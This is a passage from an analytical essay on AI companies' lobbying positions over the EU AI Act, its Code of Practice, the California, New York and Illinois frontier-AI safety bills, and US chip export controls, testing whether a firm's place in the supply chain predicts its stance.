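OpenAI made a narrower argument in a September 2022 white paper. The French draft exempted a developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would reward developers for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting any developer that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection is a good one, but the amendment would also have kept GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, out of the high-risk category. The company's stance therefore counts as "oppose," though it was closer to "support if amended" than Google's or Microsoft's. OpenAI later told TIME that it had commented at the request of EU policymakers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI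 Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*.

In October 2023, negotiators were considering a top tier of duties, including outside audits, for the most capable models. Company papers in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) show that Google and Microsoft disagreed about it. Microsoft proposed that the rules cover only that tier. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, comparing it to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the result. The theory predicts that both companies would oppose the tier, so Microsoft's stance partly contradicts it. Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, which may have made duties on the developer easier to accept. But a month earlier it had also asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, so it was accepting the tier while trying to weaken the checks within it.

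By then two European start-ups had become the more effective lobbyists. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). It insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications and leave models alone. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, agreed. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he compared a model to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware, and put responsibility for safe distribution on "the application maker." Mistral had just released an open-weight model that would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which the leading American models refused to do. Mensch said this was deliberate, but accepted that developers should supply tools for adding safeguards.

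Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, called for more AI regulation in 2022, when he was France's digital minister. A year later he wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. His reversal fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the new job changed his mind, because the draft law had also changed in the meantime.

The start-ups' governments argued on their behalf. On November 9, 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models at a Council meeting, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The three countries then proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, without penalties at first, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported. They argued in a joint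 paper that the risk lay in the application of AI rather than in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Fortune (2023) explained that under their plan, strict rules could cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. As a company that sold models, Mistral had its own reasons to want the duties to fall on firms downstream, so its position can be explained without Microsoft's influence.

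The prediction about model developers therefore fits the evidence well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also lists Meta among the companies that lobbied against strict duties on general-purpose models, but found no public position on the Act from Anthropic or xAI. A general dislike of regulation would also explain why developers opposed the duties, but it explains less well why several of them proposed shifting the duties to their own customers.

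### What their customers asked for

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, provides the best evidence on the other side. Its *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* asked for developers to make their models comply with the Act as far as possible before selling them. Most of its argument concerned information. A small company that reaches a model through an API cannot inspect the training data, write the full technical documentation or check how the developer managed risk, yet the Act would require all of this for a high-risk product.

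Placing such duties upstream can also lower the total cost of compliance. If 300 companies build on one model and each must spend €50,000 on the same test, together they spend €15 million on work that the developer could do once. The complements model leaves out this saving because it assumes the regulatory cost is the same whichever firm bears it.

Microsoft's point about purpose holds for some harms, but the customers had the stronger case on catastrophic risk. A developer can't check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly without knowing how an employer will use it. But whether a model will help someone build a weapon depends largely on its training, and the developer is much better placed to test for that.

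In December 2023, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* called for third-party assessments of large, dominant models and welcomed lighter treatment for smaller European developers. It proposed identifying the large models by computing power, number of end users and number of business customers. Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* reported the Alliance's warning that self-regulation would shift responsibility for compliance to downstream companies. This position is close to what the theory predicts for application builders, who should favor burdens on the suppliers they depend on and more competition among those suppliers.

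Other groups that spoke for small companies took the opposite side. In September 2022 BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft founded, circulated a letter urging EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. Schyns reports that large technology companies asked some of the Alliance's members to sign, and that the Alliance advised them not to. Allied for Startups signed. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but it told Schyns that it forms its positions with its start-up members and that the duties would also cover many European start-ups. Neither the letter nor the Alliance's statement can show what a typical application builder wanted, but the statement is the better guide because model developers do not appear to have funded it.

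Larger European companies are harder to explain with the theory. In 2023 about 150 of them signed an open letter against the Parliament's draft, warning of "disproportionate compliance costs" for companies that develop or implement foundation models. Cédric O helped start the letter, along with the chairman of Airbus and a venture capital investor. That November the trade association DigitalEurope (2023) asked lawmakers not to regulate new European model developers "out of existence." Its members include SAP and Airbus as well as Google and Apple (Digital Watch, *Tech giants and digital associations warn EU against overregulation of AI*).

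Ownership may explain some of this. Fortune noted that SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, so they stood to lose as shareholders from duties that might have helped them as customers. But ownership can hardly explain 150 signatures, so the open letter remains evidence against the prediction that companies that use models will support duties on the companies that make them.

### The final duties

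In December 2023, negotiators reached a deal that kept the duties on companies that sell or use high-risk systems and also placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. Every such developer must document its model, give downstream companies the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless a model poses systemic risk.

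Systemic risk is the part of the Act that deals with catastrophe. The Act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must:

- test it, including with attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

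Both start-ups found this acceptable. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable," and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, credited last-minute improvements. Corporate Europe Observatory believed at the time that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, which would have left both companies with only the basic duties. A commentary in the legal journal Verfassungsblog (2023) objected to this gap and argued that lawmakers should have required safety testing for all foundation models.

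### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties in general terms, so the EU arranged for a voluntary code that explains how a developer can meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It came out on July 10, 2025, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with catastrophic risk, and it applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

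A company can sign the Code without supporting the law, because the duties apply whether it signs or not, and signing reduces the burden. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also sit on a task force that discusses with the Commission how to apply the Code.

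The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories. Anthropic gave the most favorable reasons for signing, saying the Code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that the company had long championed. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* described the Code as a framework for complying with the Act and announced a campaign to expand in Europe, where OpenAI has some of its largest subscriber markets.

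Google was less happy about signing. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said it hoped the Code would give Europeans access to "secure, first-rate AI tools," but that the Code and the Act risked slowing AI in Europe. Kroet (2025), in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*, reported that Google's specific complaints were about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Reuters in July that the company would likely sign, according to China Daily (2025). Legal certainty would have been reason enough to sign for Microsoft and Amazon, which both have large cloud businesses in Europe.

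Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so catastrophic risk is the only area where it joined the companies that signed the whole Code. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said other parts of the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation," according to Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Because xAI didn't sign the other chapters, it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

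Meta refused all three chapters. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would "stunt European companies looking to build businesses on top of" frontier models (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He aimed that last argument at firms in the application layer. It would be right if the Code kept models out of Europe or made them more expensive, but one developer's refusal is little evidence that it would.

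### Why Meta and Mistral parted

Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice before OpenAI did, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Meta and Mistral took different sides on the code even though both publish open-weight models, so publishing open weights doesn't by itself predict a firm's stance. Other signatories, including Black Forest Labs and Pleias, also publish open weights.

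The difference in their customers better explains why Mistral signed the Code and Meta refused. Mistral sells models to businesses and governments, and Mensch told Sifted in 2023 that many European buyers would not want to rely on American providers. Signing the EU's own code helps a company with that pitch win contracts. Meta mostly gives its models away, so it had few model customers to reassure. Refusing still exposed Meta to the risk of closer inspection, which suggests that it expected the Code's requirements to be a greater burden.

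Bargaining and politics may also have mattered. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta's chief lobbyist warned early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and that Google had cast doubt on its own participation. Google eventually signed. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and Meta may have counted on that support, whereas Mistral had no comparable backer outside Europe.

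Mistral's signature also doesn't show that it was enthusiastic about the law. On July 3, 2025, about a week before it committed to the Code, it joined Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that the Commission declined. A company can want a law delayed and still choose the easiest way to comply once it applies. Mensch had said in March that the Act was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem, according to Bertuzzi (2025).

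### Industrial users and the Digital Omnibus

Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy signed the request for a pause as well, according to BeBeez. Dozens of start-ups had made the same request days earlier, including Lovable, whose product writes software using other companies' models. Siemens and SAP also called for looser rules that summer. All of these companies buy AI models or build on them, so they seem to contradict the theory.

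The most likely reason is that the Act regulates them too. A manufacturer that puts AI into machinery or medical equipment, or a software company whose product screens job applicants, may be selling a high-risk system. DigitalEurope cited Commission data showing that a company with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 to bring one AI-enabled product to market under the Act. Industrial companies had also taken an interest long before foundation models dominated the debate. By mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 12 meetings on AI with Siemens and nine with Bosch, compared with 14 with Microsoft.

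A pause would have relieved both layers, so a company's request for a pause doesn't show where it wanted the duties to fall. A proper test of the prediction would ask these companies about the model duties alone. The 2023 open letter came closer to that test, and in it the larger industrial companies sided with the developers.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, eventually gave the industrial companies much of what they wanted. It took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month. Those duties fall mainly on companies that build or use applications, and the model developers got no comparable delay.

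Companies in several layers had pushed for simpler rules. The European AI Forum (2025), which represents start-ups and smaller AI companies, argued that existing EU laws burdened them, and asked for changes to the AI Act and to rules on compliance, data access and cybersecurity. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl claimed that the Omnibus resulted largely from lobbying by big technology companies. Both accounts can be true. Start-ups and large companies alike wanted lighter rules, so the Omnibus is weak evidence on whether a firm's layer predicts its stance.

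The Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties on August 2, 2026, as scheduled, although some companies had asked for a two-year pause. For models released since August 2025, it can now demand information, evaluate the model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that signed the Code can expect gentler treatment than Meta, which did not sign. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

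## State laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

American state laws are a cleaner test than the AI Act, which also regulates many of the companies that use models. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote four bills aimed almost entirely at frontier developers. The bills imposed different burdens on much the same companies, which helps to show what each company objected to.

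### Four bills

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million in computing power. The June version, analyzed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), required developers to write a safety protocol before training, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2028, they would also need a certificate from an outside auditor.

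The bill also covered the cloud layer. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose and be able to shut the training down. Both operators and developers would have to publish uniform prices.

In August, legislators removed a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, but kept the customer checks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

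Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and relies on disclosure. Any developer above the same computing threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but the developer sets the framework's standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators satisfied opponents by dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing whistleblower protection for contractors.

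New York's RAISE Act was weakened in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law that takes effect in January 2027 allows $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an audit requirement was also dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

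Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, borrows much of its text from the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But it restores a requirement for independent audits, which must take place every year. Neither of the other two states requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

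| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training cost | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework, incident reports, yearly audit from 2028 |
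| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Duties on other layers | Customer checks by cluster operators, with fines from $50,000 | None | None | None |

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined $100 million for a first violation. Under SB 53, it could be fined $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law's main duties start to apply.

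### Who took which side

The table below shows each company's own position, with trade associations in a separate column. A dash means the company has no recorded position. CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

| Layer | Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Illinois bills | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | – | – | – | – |
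| Cloud | Amazon | – | – | – | CCIA opposed SB 1047 and RAISE, and SB 53 unless amended |
| Cloud and models | Microsoft | Silent | – | – | BSA opposed SB 1047 unless amended |
| Cloud and models | Google | Oppose | – | – | CCIA, as above; TechNet opposed SB 1047, and SB 53 unless amended |
| Models | Meta | Oppose | – | – | CCIA, as above; Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance opposed RAISE |
| Models | OpenAI | Oppose | – | Support SB 3444 and SB 315 | – |
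| Models | Anthropic | Support if amended | Support | Support SB 3261 and SB 315 | – |
| Models | xAI | Support (Elon Musk) | – | – | – |
| Applications | Elicit, Depict.ai | Support | Support | – | – |
| Applications | Founders of over 130 start-ups | Oppose | – | – | – |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Oppose | – | – | – |

Musk gave his view in a post on X, which commits a company to less than a signed letter does. OpenAI took no public stance on SB 53, according to the Future of Life Institute, but it wrote to Newsom asking California to align with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. Trade associations did nearly all the visible work on the RAISE Act. Large companies apparently preferred to leave SB 53 to their associations too, and the list of concessions suggests that this helped them.

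Chip and cloud companies mostly kept quiet, as the theory predicts for duties that fall on developers, though silence is weak evidence. No chip designer appears among the registered supporters or opponents of either California bill, and Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position on SB 1047.

SB 1047's customer checks are a better test of the theory, which predicts that cloud providers will oppose them and developers will support them. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for a coalition of associations, objected that the checks would violate privacy and push customers away from American cloud providers. But Anthropic, a developer, also opposed the checks, contrary to the prediction. It asked legislators to delete them, arguing that they duplicated federal requirements and had little to do with developer safety. It also wanted the uniform pricing rule removed.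 Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so Anthropic may have wanted to spare them the cost of complying or protect its own terms with them.

### Start-ups and their investors

The largest group of start-ups to take a side on SB 1047 opposed it, even though application builders would be expected to favor duties on developers. Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, and more than 130 founders signed a letter warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech," according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

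In a detailed letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) claimed that practically anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The June text does not support this. It defines a developer as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 30% of the computation that makes a model covered. A start-up adapting a model to draft contracts would use far less. Ghaffary (2024) reports that by late August the bill also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

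The letter was more convincing about supply. If the state ordered a developer to shut down a model, every business built on it could suddenly lose access. The Chamber of Commerce coalition added that start-ups might never get the newest models, and that liability for other people's modifications would stop developers from releasing large models openly. Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue was another critic, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. These objections fit complement economics well, since application builders want many suppliers, including free ones.

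Andreessen Horowitz spoke for model developers as well as application builders. It told Wiener that it had investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, and that several start-ups it funded had raised well over $100 million to train models. Such companies could have become covered developers themselves.

A few small companies supported SB 1047, including Elicit, which makes a research assistant, and Depict.ai, which makes software for online shops. The June register also lists "Loveable Labs Incorporated," probably the company behind Lovable, which a year later joined the start-ups asking for a pause in the AI Act. If so, its two positions make commercial sense, because SB 1047, unlike the AI Act, exempted nearly all application builders. But Elicit grew out of a nonprofit research lab concerned with AI safety, so its support may reflect its beliefs more than its place in the supply chain.

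SB 53 is a cleaner test of the prediction because it dropped the customer checks and the liability that had worried open-weight developers. Elicit and Depict.ai backed it too. No start-up appears among its registered opponents, but the June 2024 register listed none against SB 1047 either, and more than 130 founders had signed a letter against that bill by mid-August. Application-layer firms were therefore split. Most of those on record opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill, and too few are on record about SB 53 to judge where they stand as a group.

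### Why the model developers split

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while xAI's founder, Elon Musk, supported it and Anthropic came close to doing so. All five companies train frontier models, so their place in the supply chain cannot explain the difference.

Anthropic (2024) wrote in July that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators adopted all the amendments it proposed. "Support if amended" is a fair code for this position, but only narrowly. Anthropic wanted to keep the requirement to adopt and publish a safety protocol, penalties for lying about it, and liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe. However, its amendments would have abolished the Frontier Model Division and stopped the state from judging a protocol before a catastrophe happened. This arguably removed the bill's central duty, which would make the letter opposition.

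After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but it said it was not certain and never asked him to sign.

A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53. This looks like a change of heart, but it was mainly the bill that had changed. In July 2024, Anthropic had asked for:

- developers to decide what their safety plans contain;
- no new regulatory agency;
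- no customer checks or uniform pricing;
- 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours;
- no whistleblower rules for contractors.

SB 53 contains all five, but not the liability that Anthropic had wanted in exchange for lighter supervision. In August 2024, the company had said that any law needed three elements, one of which was strong incentives to make safety plans effective. A fine of up to $1 million is a weak incentive for a company of its size. Anthropic evidently thought that transparency alone was worth having.

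Business model explains part of the split. Meta released its models openly and could not control what others did with them, so it was the most exposed to liability for modified copies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all kept their best models closed, yet they disagreed about the bill. A reputation for safety may be worth more to Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, than to a company with a mass-market chatbot. But that would also be true of Google's cloud business, and Google opposed the bill.

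Company size does not explain which companies opposed the bill most strongly. Anthropic and xAI were younger and smaller than Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, and a fixed cost is harder on a small company. If size were decisive, Anthropic and xAI should have been the strongest opponents among the companies the bill covered.

Anthropic might also have had lower compliance costs than its rivals because it had published the first policy of this kind. In Kennard's model, however, a company gains from a rule only if its compliance costs are less than half of its rivals'. Anthropic's advantage is unlikely to have been that large, since it noted in its letters that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. It also called compliance a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model.

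The best remaining explanation is that Anthropic believes the risk is real. It told Newsom that serious misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biology might be only one to three years away. More tellingly, it proposed that a developer with an inadequate safety plan share liability for a catastrophe, even if someone else had helped cause it. Developers would be expected to resist such liability, because it is the cost they can least pass on to others. The proposal could also be read as trading immediate supervision for a remote risk, and a court cannot collect more than a bankrupt developer owns. That is a real weakness in liability as a safety policy, but it gives Anthropic little reason to volunteer for it.

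Belief is also hard to measure separately from the stance it is supposed to explain. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If belief explains their companies' different stances, the companies must differ in how much weight they give that risk against other goals.

OpenAI (2024) gave a different reason for opposing SB 1047. It supported the bill's aims but argued that frontier models raised national security questions that federal agencies were better equipped to handle. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill. A good test, proposed in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, was whether OpenAI would support an identical federal law. Another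 test soon came in Illinois, where OpenAI had to decide whether to support state laws whose contents it liked.

### The liability dispute in Illinois

OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The bill would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over "critical harms" caused by their models. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described OpenAI's support as a shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills. To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish safety, security and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to a WIRED article quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). A developer that published the reports would therefore have been protected even if its negligence caused the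 harm.

Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261 (Fortune, 2026), which would have required developers to publish plans for safety and child protection and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. Hoodline's *Springfield Showdown* (2026) also put the two companies on opposite sides. These press reports agree on which company supported which bill, but they are weaker evidence than the signed letters in California, especially on whether either company wanted changes to the bill it backed.

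The bills were less directly opposed than the coverage implied, and a company could have supported both without contradicting itself. SB 3444 dealt with who pays after a catastrophe, while SB 3261 dealt mainly with disclosure, and the liability provision that Fortune described covered harm to children.

Still, SB 3444 was nearly the reverse of what Anthropic had proposed for California. Under Anthropic's 2024 proposal, a court would consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Under SB 3444, publishing the required reports would have been enough to avoid liability unless the developer had acted recklessly or worse. OpenAI's support for the bill is what the theory predicts of a model developer, since few rules could be worth more to one than immunity from claims that exceed the company's value. That support also undercuts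 OpenAI's argument that states should leave frontier models to the federal government, because an immunity law is also a state rule on catastrophic risk.

Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Legislators did pass SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to the Springfield Business Journal. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments about safety without national standards. Anthropic had raised a similar concern about audits in 2024, so its position had changed too.

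OpenAI's layer and business model had not changed since it opposed SB 1047, so they don't easily explain its support for SB 315. The burden had changed a great deal, because OpenAI already had to publish a framework in California and would soon need one in New York. The Illinois law added little except the audit. The shift fits the pattern that Vormedal and Meckling described in climate policy. Backing SB 315 may also have helped repair the damage from SB 3444, or given Congress a model that OpenAI could accept for any federal law replacing the state ones.

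### Do these laws burden small rivals?

Opponents of SB 1047 often claimed that it would protect large developers from competition. Andreessen Horowitz argued that big technology companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, whereas start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google and Amazon have helped to fund, said the bill would entrench the largest developers, although that would have benefited some of the group's own funders.

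*SB 1047 Final Takes* pointed out that OpenAI's opposition to the bill is a further problem for this claim. Google and Meta also opposed it. They may have misjudged their interests, but a simpler explanation is that they expected the bill to harm them more than it would help them.

Anthropic is the only company that could plausibly be following the strategy, but its requests are inconsistent with it. It asked California to let officials raise SB 1047's thresholds over time, when the strategy would favor low ones, and to exempt more companies that fine-tune other developers' models. It later praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies.

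The demand to cover small developers came from the law's critics. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that SB 53 should regulate risky models whatever the developer's size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The argument had merit, and Newsom had said something similar in his veto message. The expert group he appointed afterward also warned against thresholds based on developer size. The associations wanted a narrower law in most other respects, so they may have been looking for a respectable objection more than for a way to hurt start-ups.

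Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its large competitors. It told California legislators that without SB 53, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field." That would help a company that intends to keep its program anyway. But the duties are mostly fixed costs, so they can reduce competition only by driving a rival out of the market or keeping one from entering. No developer with $500 million in revenue will leave over a published framework and a $1 million fine.

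A new developer that crosses the computing threshold before it earns that much must report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It must also report on each new model, but the report has to cover little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. The developer would probably put most of this in the launch announcement anyway.

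## Export controls on chips and customer checks for cloud providers

Chip designers and cloud providers mostly kept quiet about the state laws, which required little of them, but export controls and customer checks directly affect their sales. Complement economics predicts that chip designers will oppose export controls, while American cloud providers and model developers will support them. It also predicts that chip designers and cloud providers will both oppose customer checks.

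### How the controls could prevent a catastrophe

Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can design or manufacture them. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike data or algorithms. A government that controls who buys them can stop a hostile state or a terrorist group from training a dangerous model, or at least delay it. The delay could also give leading developers time to make their own models safer.

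Customer checks apply the same idea to rented chips. If a cloud provider must also report very large training runs, the government learns about a powerful model before anyone can use it. This reporting fits the definition of catastrophic risk regulation better than an export ban does, because it concerns what a customer is building as well as where the customer is from.

Legislators have mostly justified chip controls as a way to stay ahead of China. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release about that year's main chip bill, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said the winner of the AI race would determine "the future of global military superiority." An American lead reduces the risk of catastrophe only if American companies use it to take more care, but a race for military superiority gives them a reason to hurry. Controls could also speed up the growth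 of China's own chip industry, which the U.S. government cannot regulate. A company could therefore worry a great deal about catastrophe and still oppose a particular chip control.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. About 150 countries in between faced complex limits, according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, the part most clearly linked to catastrophic misuse.

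Cloud companies could apply for a general authorization to build data centers abroad, but it came with quotas. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A provider with a million chips could therefore have installed at most 250,000 across the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there.

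Microsoft objected to these limits in a February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, warning that middle-tier countries would turn to other suppliers and that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector." Those countries included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, according to GeekWire. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, so the domestic quota would probably have had little effect on it. The limits on middle-tier countries were a bigger problem. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, had already attacked a draft of the rule as one of the most damaging the industry had ever faced.

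Nvidia also opposed the rule, as could be expected of a company that would lose sales in 150 countries. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic instead asked the Commerce Department to keep the rule and strengthen it. Anthropic wanted to lower the number of chips that middle-tier buyers could import without a license and increase funding for enforcement. In a news story reposted by Times of Ahmedabad (2025), an Nvidia spokesperson replied that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI."

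The two companies also argued about smuggling. Anthropic had written that smugglers hid chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these stories as tall tales. (TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My! Read NVIDIA’s Criticism of Anthropic* covered the exchange.)

OpenAI took a position between the two. In March 2025 it asked the White House to keep the three tiers but admit more countries to the top one. It was soon planning data centers in the United Arab Emirates, so it shared some of the cloud providers' interests.

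The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and American allies protested. It formally rescinded most of the rule 18 months later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

These stances fit the theory, under which cloud providers may oppose a chip control that also restricts their own data centers abroad. But chip designers and cloud providers were both opposed, so a general dislike of regulation would explain their stances equally well.

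### Priority for American buyers

Chipmakers and cloud providers took opposite sides on the GAIN AI Act, which senators proposed in 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. The act would have required sellers of advanced AI chips to fill American orders before selling to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

Whether American buyers benefit from such a restriction depends on how scarce chips are. Suppose a single chip designer has no production costs and can sell to both American and Chinese buyers. At a price of p, American buyers want 100 − p chips and Chinese buyers want half as many. The designer charges both groups the same price because that is most profitable here.

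| Chips available | Sales to China | Price | Chips sold to American buyers | Designer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Allowed | 70 | 30 | 3,150 |
| 45 | Banned | 55 | 45 | 2,475 |
| 100 | Allowed | 50 | 50 | 3,750 |
| 100 | Banned | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

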